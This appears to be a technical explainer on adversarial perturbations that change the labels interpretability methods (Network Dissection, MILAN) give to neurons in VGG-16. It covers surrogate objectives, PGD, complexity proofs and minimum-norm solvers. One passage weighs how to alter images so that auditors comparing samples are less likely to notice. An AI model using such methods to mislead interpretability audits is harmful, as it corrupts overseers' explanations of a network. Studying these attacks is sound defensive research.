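The size of the perturbation needed to change a neuron's explanation can depend on the target label. For unit 191 of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the smallest budget at which Srivastava and colleagues changed the label from "bus" to "bed" was 3/255, while changing it to "food" took 5/255. Their attack was approximate, so these budgets are upper bounds, and the untargeted optimum for this neuron is at most 3/255.

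*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the same result geometrically for one image and a linear classifier. The images that receive a given class fill a region with flat faces, each separating that class from one rival. The smallest perturbation is the shortest path from the image to the nearest face. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library's documentation, applies the rule to estimated lower bounds by taking the smallest targeted score over all other classes as the untargeted score.

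The concept with the second-highest score is not always the nearest target. Suppose "bus" leads "food" by 0.2 and "bed" by 0.4. If a budget of ε can close the gap to "food" by 2ε and the gap to "bed" by 8ε, "food" ties with "bus" at ε = 0.1 and "bed" does so at ε = 0.05. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers and the L2 norm, the best target is the class with the smallest ratio of score gap to the norm of the difference between its weights and the predicted class's weights.

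In their untargeted attacks, Srivastava and colleagues picked a random target rather than searching over all targets. Picking a random target worked better than only suppressing the source concept. However, a random target is unlikely to be the nearest one, so the budgets in those experiments may be well above the untargeted optimum.

### A linear example

A small constructed example has an exact solution. Let each image have three pixel values, and let a neuron's activation be

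w·x = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, with w = (2, −1, 1)

Image A = (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) shows a bus and has activation 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.8. Image B = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) shows a bed and has activation 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4. The label is the concept in the image with the higher activation, so it is "bus", with a margin of 0.4.

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the activation can change by at most

|w·δ| ≤ 2ε + ε + ε = 4ε

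The factor 4 is the L1 norm ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. To raise the activation by the full 4ε, the attacker increases every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and decreases every value with a negative weight by ε. The opposite changes lower it by 4ε.

When the attacker alters both images, A's activation falls by 4ε and B's rises by 4ε, so the margin shrinks to 0.4 − 8ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.05. The altered images are then (0.75, 0.25, 0.35) and (0.65, 0.25, 0.55), both with activation 1.6. An attacker who can alter only one image needs ε = 0.4/4 = 0.1 for a tie. All the pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so the second constraint has no effect.

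The general rule is to divide the margin by ‖w‖₁. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use it to choose each step of their attack when they measure perturbations by the L-infinity norm. The rule also applies when two images are altered. The margin then depends on six pixel values with weights (2, −1, 1, −2, 1, −1), whose L1 norm is 8, so the smallest perturbation has size 0.4/8 = 0.05. A deep network has no single list of weights w, so for classifiers, Weng and colleagues divide the margin by the largest norm of the margin's gradient near the image. This gives a lower bound on the size of the perturbation instead of its exact size.

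At ε = 0.05 the two activations are equal, and neither concept has a strictly higher score. Any larger budget makes the label "bed". For example, at ε = 0.051, B's activation exceeds A's by 0.008. The budgets that work are therefore all the numbers above 0.05, and there is no smallest one. Their infimum, or greatest lower bound, is 0.05, but the problem does not attain it.

One way around this is to count a tie as a success, which makes 0.05 the minimum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across the boundary, which gives 0.051 here. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, instead require the target's score to exceed every other score by a fixed amount. If B's activation must exceed A's by at least 0.04, the minimum is 0.44/8 = 0.055, and a perturbation of that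 size meets the requirement.

Requiring a lead guarantees that a minimum exists here because the activations change continuously with the pixels. The guarantee doesn't apply to Network Dissection, because IoU scores jump when a pixel enters or leaves the mask. In practice, if the attacker can change stored pixel values only in whole steps of 1/255, there are finitely many perturbations to compare, so a minimum exists whenever at least one succeeds. The smallest successful budget in the example is 13 steps, or about 0.051.

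### How many images may change

Srivastava and colleagues' formula doesn't limit the number of altered images. Once one image has changed by 3/255, the attacker can change all the others by as much without raising the objective. In the experiments, however, the attacks on Network Dissection altered fewer than 10% of the probing images, and the main demonstration, on unit 191, altered 2,532 images, or 4%. Srivastava and colleagues explain the 10% figure by noting that most concepts appear in fewer than 5% of the images. The restriction seems to come from how common the concepts are, not from a search for the fewest images that would work.

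The problem can also include the constraint that at most m of the perturbations δ_j are nonzero. Lowering m rules out some solutions, so it can only raise the optimum or leave it unchanged. In the linear example, allowing only one perturbed image instead of two doubles the optimum.

One could also change the objective itself, and minimise the sum of the images' norms or the number of altered images. The three objectives favour different attacks in the linear example:

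| Objective | Best attack | Value at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Largest norm of any image | Change both images by 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the norms | Any division of 0.1 between the two images | 0.1 |
| Number of altered images | Change one image by 0.1 | 1 |

Many solutions minimise the sum here only because the neuron is equally sensitive to both images. In a deep network, the sensitivity varies from image to image. If a change of ε could move B's activation by 8ε and A's by 4ε, changing B alone by 0.05 would give the smallest sum, while changing both by about 0.033 would give the smallest maximum. Similarly, within a single image, *Partition-based formulations* shows that minimising the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, concentrates the change in a few of them, whereas minimising the L-infinity norm does not.

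The right objective depends on how someone might detect the attack. If an auditor looks at the images one at a time, it makes sense to minimise the maximum perturbation, since the most heavily altered image is the most likely to look wrong. The number of altered images matters more if the auditor has trustworthy copies and compares a random sample of them with the developer's images. If 800 of 36,500 images have changed, as in the demonstration on MILAN, a sample of 100 will include at least one altered image about 89% of the time. If every image has changed, comparing one is enough, however small the change. Minimising only the number of altered images would be a poor objective, because it would let the attacker replace a few photographs with completely different ones. An attacker who fears both kinds of check could minimise the number of altered images under a fixed perturbation limit,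 such as 2/255.

When a label depends on an average, altering fewer images can require a much larger change to each one. Suppose the dataset held 100 copies of A and 100 of B, and the neuron's label depended on the mean activation for each concept. Altering all 200 images would produce a tie at ε = 0.05, but altering a quarter of each would require ε = 0.2. Network Dissection's label depends instead on where the top 0.5% of activations fall. Many images contribute nothing to the masks, which may help explain why altering a few per cent of the dataset is enough.

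In the exact problem, allowing the attacker to alter more images can never make the result worse, because the attacker can leave the extra ones unchanged. In the approximate attack on MILAN, it can. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the number of altered images for unit 191, the new description came closer to "beds" at first, then moved far away once the number passed 400. They suggest that altering too many images also affects the neuron's activations for unrelated concepts. Their main demonstration changed the same neuron's description to "beds" with 800 altered images, so the turning point probably depends on the attack's other settings.

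## Why is the problem hard to solve exactly?

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the difficulty to non-convexity, since a deep network and its activation maps are both non-convex. They optimise a differentiable surrogate objective instead. Their explanation is correct but incomplete, because even if a neuron's activation were a weighted sum of the pixels, a solver would still have no gradient to follow and an enormous number of possible masks to compare.

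### What convexity would guarantee

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex and a ring isn't. A function g is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph:

g(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λg(x) + (1 − λ)g(y) for every λ between 0 and 1

Convex optimisation means minimising a convex function over a convex set. Every local minimum in such a problem is also a global one, so a solver that can't improve its answer by small steps has found the best answer. Suppose a solver stops at a point p with value 3, although another allowed point q has value 1. Every point on the line from p to q is also allowed, and a tenth of the way along it the value is at most 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Shorter steps towards q also lower the value, so p is not a local minimum.

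Much of the neuron-label problem is convex. The objective, the largest change to any pixel value, is a convex function, and the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1 defines a convex set. The problem as a whole is non-convex because of the constraint that the label must change.

### A neuron with two separate solutions

In a constructed example, an image has a single pixel x between 0 and 1, and a neuron has the activation

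a(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.6)

The activation rises to 0.3 at x = 0.3, falls back to 0 at x = 0.6, and rises again to 0.8 at x = 1. Suppose the attacker needs a(x) ≥ 0.25. This inequality holds on two separate intervals, [0.25, 0.35] and [0.725, 1]. The set of solutions is not convex, because x = 0.3 and x = 0.8 are both solutions but their midpoint, 0.55, has an activation of only 0.05.

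Now let the original pixel be x = 0.55. The slope there is −1, so gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step uphill, moves left. It meets the condition at x = 0.35, a distance of 0.20, but the nearest solution is x = 0.725, which is 0.175 to the right. If the attacker needs a(x) ≥ 0.4 instead, gradient ascent stops at the peak at x = 0.3, where the activation is 0.3, and misses the solution at x = 0.8.

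An exact method can solve this example by cutting the line at the kinks. The activation is linear between kinks, so the nearest point with a(x) ≥ 0.25 on each piece is easy to find. The distance to that point is 0.25 on [0, 0.3], 0.20 on [0.3, 0.6] and 0.175 on [0.6, 1]. The smallest distance, 0.175, is provably the answer because the pieces cover the whole line. Each piece corresponds to one combination of ReLUs that are on or off, and a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check.

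A convex activation would not avoid this. The function |x − 0.5| is convex, but it reaches 0.4 only near the two ends of the interval. Convexity helps an attacker who wants to lower the activation on buses, but raising the activation on beds needs a concave function, which is a convex one turned upside down. Only linear functions, with or without an added constant, are both convex and concave.

### Many acceptable labels

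The solutions can form separate regions even when every score is linear. Suppose "bus" always scores 0.7, "bed" scores x and "food" scores 1 − x. At x = 0.5, the label is "bus". It changes to "bed" when x is above 0.7 and to "food" when x is below 0.3, so an attacker who accepts any new label has two regions to search.

This form of non-convexity adds little difficulty by itself, because an attacker can solve for each target separately and take the smallest of the resulting perturbations as the untargeted optimum. But MILAN has no finite list of descriptions, so an attacker can't try every target.

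### Scores that change in jumps

The linear neuron from the earlier example had an activation of 1.8 on a picture of a bus and 1.4 on a picture of a bed. Suppose the mask covers whichever picture has the higher activation, so "bus" has an IoU of 1 and "bed" an IoU of 0. Changing every pixel value by 0.04 in the best direction brings the activations to 1.64 and 1.56. This closes most of the gap, but the mask still covers the bus, so neither IoU changes. The IoUs swap once the change exceeds 0.05.

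The mask changes only in jumps as the activation changes, so its gradient with respect to the activation is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. By the chain rule, this gradient is a factor in the gradient of the IoU with respect to a pixel, which is therefore also zero almost everywhere, however steeply the activation changes with the pixel. The argmax adds another jump, because the label stays the same until another concept's score overtakes the current one's.

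A zero gradient in this problem means only that no pixel is about to enter or leave the mask. Because the problem isn't convex, a zero gradient doesn't prove that the solver has reached the optimum.

MILAN is a partial exception because its captioning network receives the images as well as the masks, so its score can respond to a small change in a pixel. But the resulting gradient can be used only to mislead the captioning network, not to change the neuron's mask.

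### A threshold that depends on every image

Network Dissection sets a neuron's threshold so that a fixed share of all its activations lies above it. Suppose five images each contribute one activation, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the mask keeps the two highest. The 9 falls on a bus, the 5 on a bed, and the others on unlabelled background. The mask contains the 9 and the 7, which gives "bus" an IoU of 1/2 and "bed" an IoU of 0. If the attacker lowers the 9 to 4, the two highest activations are 7 and 5. The 5 enters the mask even though its image is unchanged, and the label changes to "bed".

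Two changes can also have an effect together that neither has alone. Lowering the 9 to 6 doesn't change the mask, and neither does raising the 5 to 6.5. If the attacker does both, the mask contains the 7 and the 6.5, and the label becomes "bed". A solver that tried one image at a time would discard both changes as useless.

The IoU adds up pixels from all the images, whether the threshold is fixed or a quantile. With a fixed threshold, each image's mask would depend only on that image, but a quantile threshold makes the masks depend on one another too.

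The quantile also makes the problem hard for a linear neuron. Once a solver has fixed which pixels belong to the mask, the remaining conditions require every activation inside the mask to exceed every activation outside it. For a linear neuron, these conditions define a convex set, but there is one such set for each possible mask. Five activations allow 10 two-pixel masks, and the earlier constructed example, with 500 mask pixels out of 100,000, allows more than 10^1000 masks.

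### Billions of variables

An attacker who may alter all of Broden has about 9.5 billion colour values to choose. The attack on unit 191 altered only 2,532 images, but that still meant choosing about 380 million values.

The neuron-label problem is hard to solve exactly because every altered image needs its own copy of the network's ReLUs, and every ReLU adds an on-or-off choice. Linear programs, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, have no such choices, and algorithms can solve them in a time that grows only moderately with their size.

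*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an exact solver for ReLU networks. To show that a network gives similar outputs for any two nearby inputs, Katz and colleagues had to encode two copies of the network side by side. Even with just two copies, they succeeded only on small networks, partly because the number of ReLUs had doubled.

### What stops a solver first

One can test Srivastava and colleagues' explanation by removing one difficulty at a time. If the neuron were linear, its activation maps would be convex, but the IoU would still have a zero gradient, so a solver that followed that gradient would not move from the original images.

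The surrogate objective keeps the deep network but removes the jumps by using average activations in place of masks and labels. It is still non-convex because it contains the same network, yet projected gradient descent on it does change labels. The zero gradients are therefore the first obstacle for a direct gradient-based solver. Srivastava and colleagues name only non-convexity as the reason for the difficulty, although they do say that they wanted a differentiable objective.

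Non-convexity makes it hard to show that a perturbation is the smallest possible. In the one-pixel example, ascent had a useful gradient and found a valid solution, but nothing at x = 0.35 indicated that a closer one existed on the other side.

The same thing happens in real networks. Parker and colleagues minimised the L1 norm of the change to a handwritten digit on a network of 5 million parameters. One formulation of the problem gave a change of size 6.1 and another gave 5.9, so the first was not the minimum, and the second may not be either. Lower bounds can narrow the uncertainty, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports that, for networks with normal or adversarial training, the bounds on ten handwritten digits were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the perturbations that attacks found.

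An exact solver doesn't need gradients, so the jumps don't stop it in the same way. It can use a 0 or 1 variable to represent whether each pixel is in the mask. The jumps then add to the number of combinations the solver may have to examine.

### What the complexity results prove

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and belongs to NP. Most researchers believe no efficient algorithm for these problems exists, but nobody has proved it.

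Katz and colleagues asked whether some input to a given ReLU network satisfies a list of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. For example, the constraints could require an image within 3/255 of the original for which "bed" outscores "bus". They claimed that the general problem is NP-complete.

Their argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and replace "not r" by 1 − r. For a clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

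y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each y equals 1 if at least one value in its clause is true and 0 if none is. With n clauses, the y's sum to n exactly when all the clauses are true. An efficient way to find an input with output n would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a check meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but it also accepts 0.5. For example, the clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" contradict each other, yet both give y = 1 when p = 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, so the theorem holds. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however, an efficient algorithm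 can try every on-or-off combination and solve a linear program for each.

These results all concern the worst case. An efficient algorithm for every network would have to handle networks built from 3-SAT problems, which nobody would train. One might hope that these networks are hard only because their weights fit together perfectly, and that a little noise would make them easy.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that exact verification remains hard for at least one level of random noise in the network's parameters. The proof turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose highest possible output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Telling formulas with u = 0 apart from those with u at least m/10 is NP-hard. The highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m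 in the second, so the gap grows with m.

Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but the chance that it closes the gap and changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). So no exact verifier can run in polynomial expected time on noisy versions of every network, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

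A small construction extends these proofs to neuron labels, which none of them address. It uses an image of a bus and an image of a bed, each with a one-pixel activation map, and a mask that covers the higher activation. The bus image has a fixed activation τ, and the attacker may alter only the bed image. The attacker can change the label to "bed" exactly when some allowed perturbation raises the bed image's activation above τ. Deciding whether a network's output can exceed a given value within a range of inputs is NP-hard for Soltanalian's networks. Finding the smallest label-changing perturbation is therefore NP-hard too, at least when the attacker can alter only some of the images.

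Even finding a perturbation close to the smallest is hard under the L1 norm, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network of n neurons, where o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes the trend as networks grow and doesn't give a bound for any particular size.

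Their proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. Each input of the network stands for one set, and the output becomes positive when the chosen sets cover every element. The L1 norm in effect counts the chosen sets. But the L-infinity norm is the same whether one input or every input is raised to 1, so the construction doesn't apply to the objective that Srivastava and colleagues use.

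*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that approximating the highest output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. This result is about the output, not the size of the perturbation. The paper also shows that methods that enumerate the network's linear pieces are essentially the best possible if 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis assumes. The running time of these methods has an exponent proportional to the number of inputs, which is 150,528 for even a single probing image.

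### How large a network can exact methods handle?

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and only five inputs. In principle, 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. For the ten safety properties in the main test, the deepest chain of nested splits was at most 69 on average. Reluplex still timed out on some of these properties.

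They also checked whether an L-infinity perturbation could change the network's advice. For one of the five inputs they tried, Reluplex proved at every budget that no such perturbation existed:

| Budget | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds (about 4 hours) |

Larger perturbation budgets probably make the problem slower to solve because they let more ReLUs switch on or off. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls these ReLUs unstable. The others keep the same state throughout the allowed range, so a solver can treat them as linear. In 2018, Weng and colleagues described the solver Reluplex as computationally infeasible even for a small classifier of handwritten digits.

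Exact methods have improved since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Soltanalian cites the competition as evidence of continuing progress, but also of large differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The number of neurons is therefore not a reliable way to predict whether a verifier can handle a network. In 2026, Soltanalian computed exact optima for networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs to check the theorem, not to find the largest solvable network.

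Methods that don't prove optimality have handled some much larger networks. Parker and colleagues wrote their digit problem in two ways. When the solver had a separate variable for every neuron, it took more than three hours on a network of 5 million parameters and failed to finish within five hours on one of 18 million. When it could only query the network for outputs and derivatives, it handled 274 million parameters in three seconds on a graphics processor. However, the second version could only search for a local optimum, because a global solver needs the formulas inside the network.

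The exact problem for unit 191 would be much larger than any of these. VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers apply about 13.5 million ReLUs to one image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 34 billion ReLUs across the 2,532 images that Srivastava and colleagues altered. Even if only one in a thousand of those ReLUs could switch on or off within the budget, the problem would still include about 34 million on-or-off choices, plus the variables for the masks.

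## How is a solution approximated?

Srivastava and colleagues replace the required label change with a quantity that responds to every pixel, namely the neuron's average activation on the parts of an image that show a given concept. They lower this average for the source concept and raise it for the target concept while keeping the perturbation within a fixed limit. They then run the labelling method on the altered images to check whether the label has changed.

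### The surrogate objective

For neuron i, concept c and image x, Srivastava and colleagues define the average activation as

avg(i, c, x) = Σ_k B(f_i(x))_k · L_c(x)_k / Σ_k L_c(x)_k

Here k runs over the pixels, B(f_i(x)) is the activation map stretched to image size, and L_c(x) is 1 where the image shows c and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a stretched map has four pixels with activations 6, 2, 1 and 3. If a bus covers the first two pixels and a bed covers the last, the average activation is 4 for "bus" and 3 for "bed".

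With source concept s and target concept t, the attacker solves this problem for each image x_j:

minimise over δ_j: avg(i, s, x_j + δ_j) − avg(i, t, x_j + δ_j)
subject to ‖δ_j‖∞ ≤ ε
and x_j + δ_j ∈ [0, 1]^l

In the four-pixel image, the objective starts at 4 − 3 = 1. If a perturbation changes the activations to 5, 1, 1 and 4, the objective falls to 3 − 4 = −1. Unlike the IoU, it changes even when no pixel enters or leaves the mask, so it has a gradient that an attacker can follow.

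The objective for one image doesn't depend on any other image, so for unit 191 the attacker has 2,532 separate problems with 150,528 values each, instead of one problem with 380 million values. Srivastava and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with a single consumer graphics card.

Most pictures of buses don't contain a bed. For these pictures, the formula divides zero by zero in the term for "bed", so that term should presumably be left out. The attacker then lowers the neuron's activation in pictures of buses, raises it in pictures of beds, and has nothing to optimise in pictures with neither.

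The attacker can find changes that have an effect only in combination, even though it works on one image at a time. In the earlier five-image example, lowering the 9 to 6 and raising the 5 to 6.5 together changed the label, though neither change did alone. The attacker makes both changes because each improves the surrogate objective on its own.

### Lowering the source concept alone

Srivastava and colleagues also tried a simpler objective for untargeted attacks, which keeps only the first term:

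minimise over δ_j: avg(i, s, x_j + δ_j)

This lowers the activation on buses without controlling which pixels enter the mask instead. The quantile fixes the size of the mask, so other pixels must replace those that leave. In the earlier example, 300 of the 500 mask pixels were on buses and 100 on beds. Suppose the attacker pushes 150 bus pixels out of the mask. If the replacements all fall on unlabelled background, the IoU is 150/2,350 = 0.064 for "bus" and still 0.053 for "bed", so the label stays "bus". If they all fall on beds, the IoU for "bed" rises to 250/1,750 = 0.143 and the label changes.

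This probably explains why the two-concept objective worked better in their experiments even when any new label would do and they picked the target at random.

### Where the concept masks come from

The attacker needs L_c(x) to know which activations to average. Broden's annotations provide it directly for Network Dissection, and a segmentation model can provide it for images without annotations.

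MILAN doesn't use concept masks, and a company might offer Network Dissection as a cloud service that keeps its segmentations private. In these cases, Srivastava and colleagues run the labelling method on the unaltered images first. If it labels a neuron "bed", they use that neuron's own activation masks as the masks for "bed":

L_c(x) = M_i(x), where c is the label of neuron i

To change a neuron's explanation from "bus" to "bed", the attacker lowers the neuron's activation within its own mask and raises it where a neuron labeled "bed" was active. This substitute mask is only as accurate as the label, so if the "bed" neuron also responds to sofas, the attack will raise the activation on sofas too.

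The attack on Network Dissection was weaker with these masks than with the annotations, but it still changed the labels of many neurons. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that hiding the similarity function is not a viable defence.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Srivastava and colleagues minimise the surrogate with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let J be the objective for one image. Under the L-infinity norm, one step is

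δ ← δ − α · sign(∇J(x + δ))
δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)
δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x

The first line moves every pixel value by the step size α in whichever direction lowers J. It uses only the sign of the gradient because changing more pixels by the same amount doesn't increase the L-infinity norm. If J were linear, no other step of this size would lower it more, as the linear example showed. The other two lines project each pixel value back into the allowed range. With ε = 0.02, a value that started at 0.99 must stay between 0.97 and 1.

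*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses nearly the same procedure to raise or lower a single output of a network, but enforces the valid pixel range only after the last step. With a single step of size α = ε, the procedure becomes the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that requires less computation.

For the linear neuron from the earlier sections, with weights (2, −1, 1), PGD with ε = 0.06 and α = 0.04 takes two steps to change the label. The first step changes the bus image by (−0.04, 0.04, −0.04) and the bed image by the opposite amounts, which isn't enough to change the label. The second step would increase the size of every change to 0.08, but the projection reduces it to 0.06. The activations are then 1.56 on the bus image and 1.64 on the bed image, so the label becomes "bed".

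### What the surrogate leaves out

The surrogate contains neither the threshold T_i nor the mask. Suppose four bed pixels each have an activation of 1 and the threshold is 5. Raising all four to 3 brings their average to 3 but adds no pixels to the mask. Raising just one to 6 adds a pixel to the mask but brings the average only to 2.25. The first change therefore scores better on the surrogate, even though it has no effect on the label.

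It also doesn't account for how large each concept is within an image. If a picture shows a large bus and a tiny bed, the two averages count equally, although the bus can contribute far more pixels to the IoU.

Scores for other concepts are missing too. Raising the activation on beds also raises it on other concepts those pixels show, such as furniture, so "furniture" may end up with the highest score. When Srivastava and colleagues measured how the attack on MILAN affected accuracy, they accepted either "beds" or "furniture" as a success.

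The objective doesn't include the label, so the attacker can't tell from the objective's value when to stop. An attack on a classifier can stop once another class's score exceeds the original's. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) therefore caps its objective at 0.01 above the point where the two scores tie, so that the solver doesn't waste effort making the network more confident in the wrong class. For a neuron's label, the corresponding value would depend on the threshold and on every other concept's score.

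Finally, PGD keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit ε but does not minimise its size. In the linear example, it changed every pixel value by the full 0.06, although 0.051 would have been enough.

### From a fixed budget to an upper bound

One can estimate the smallest perturbation by running the attack at several budgets and keeping the smallest budget that works. For unit 191, Srivastava and colleagues found that a budget of 2/255 only lowered the IoU for "bus" from 0.15 to 0.10, while the successful attack at 3/255 gave "bed" an IoU of 0.17. They also changed unit 482 from "pot" to "stove" at 3/255. The budget of a successful attack is an upper bound on the minimum, so the minimum for each unit is at most 3/255.

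Their larger experiments tested only perturbation sizes of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255. A neuron's label that first changed at 4/255 might also have changed at 3/255, so a finer search with the same attack could lower the bound.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, automates such a search. The search starts with a budget of 1/255 for the L-infinity norm, then doubles the budget after each failure or halves it after each success. Once one budget has failed and another has worked, binary search narrows the range between them. The benchmark allows ten runs, which together may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network.

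If the attacker used whole steps of 1/255 for unit 191, the runs at 1/255 and 2/255 would presumably fail and the run at 4/255 would succeed. A final run at 3/255 would then give the same bound as before.

Bisection assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. This holds for the exact problem but not necessarily for PGD, which may take a different path when the budget changes. The smallest budget at which PGD succeeds during the search is still a valid upper bound on the true minimum, but bisection may miss a smaller budget that also works.

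A failed run doesn't give a lower bound, because gradient ascent can get stuck at a peak, as it did in the one-pixel example. A larger budget wouldn't help there, because the slope would still lead to the same peak. Restarting from a random point, such as 0.7, would help.

Liang and colleagues show that a solver's failure to find adversarial perturbations can be misleading for real classifiers. They attacked a network that correctly classified 90.8% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When their solver used cross-entropy, a common training loss, as the objective with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the network still classified 88.7% correctly and looked almost immune. When they changed only the objective, to the margin between the class scores, accuracy fell to 68.2%.

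An attack can also fail because it stops too soon. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used package, for more steps than its default limit. On many images, the attacks found their best result only after that limit, and the number of steps needed varied by image. A neuron that keeps its label at 2/255 may therefore be robust, or PGD may have needed another starting point, another target or more steps.

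### Solvers that minimise the size directly

Researchers have built solvers for classifiers that search for the smallest perturbation without rerunning an attack at each budget. The solvers differ mainly in how they balance keeping the perturbation small with changing the class.

**Penalty methods.** In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty method, minimising a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from past gradients. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex. Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but tried different losses. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes their attack as also minimising the perturbation while requiring a misclassification.

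If the weight on size is too high, the best solution leaves the class unchanged. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik et al., 2025) uses this in particle physics. Its objective adds the size of the changes, each measured relative to the uncertainty of the detector's reading, to the squared distance between the network's score and a target score. If changing the class would require implausible readings, the minimum keeps the original class, which suggests that the classification is robust. This behaviour is a drawback when the goal is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

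**Repeated linear approximation.** DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the classifier as linear near the current image. It computes the smallest step that would reach the boundary of another class, takes it, and repeats from the new image. In the one-pixel example with a required activation of 0.25, a single step reaches the solution on the left, and the linear approximation does not reveal the closer one on the right.

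Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) takes gradient steps like PGD but changes the budget as it goes. After a success, the budget shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure it grows. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe this rule and build it into Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The budget starts at a gradient-based estimate of the distance to the boundary, and the step size grows and shrinks with the budget.

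**General constrained solvers.** You can also give the whole problem to a solver that accepts arbitrary constraints. Standard packages such as Knitro and IPOPT are designed for smooth functions, which rules out ReLU and the L-infinity norm. Liang and colleagues instead use PyGRANSO, which handles non-smooth functions. *NCVX* (2022) presents PyGRANSO as a general tool for constrained deep learning and includes finding minimum perturbations as an application.

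The L-infinity norm is still hard to minimise directly, because its gradient involves only the pixels with the largest change, so each step may adjust just a handful of them. Liang and colleagues therefore minimise a budget t, with the constraint that no pixel value changes by more than t, as in the second form of the neuron-label problem. This creates thousands of constraints even for a small image, which they combine into one by requiring the L2 norm of the constraint violations to be zero. They also run the optimisation from ten random starting points for 50 iterations each and continue only the most promising run.

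PyGRANSO reports how far the result violates the constraints and how close it is to a point where small steps bring no improvement, while PGD with a fixed number of steps reports neither. Even a result that is perfect on both measures could be only a local minimum.

### How close the solvers get

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes per image. Nobody knows the true minimum for these networks, so they used the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image as the reference. An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference on every image, and less if it needs larger perturbations or fails.

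Under the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, four of the five best attacks were fixed-budget attacks combined with bisection. Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, and a version of it that tries several target classes scored 97.6%. Plain PGD came fourth. On ImageNet, FMN came third, and the top five all scored between 97% and 99.2%. These results suggest that running PGD at several budgets, as Srivastava and colleagues did, is a reasonable way to look for small L-infinity perturbations, although a finer search and an adaptive step size would probably lower their bounds.

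DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner were among the worst attacks on CIFAR-10 under this norm, at 46.8% and 62.5%. But DeepFool used only about 130 forward passes, so it is better suited to a quick estimate. The limit of 2,000 passes put Carlini–Wagner at a disadvantage, because most implementations run 10,000 steps by default and repeat them several times.

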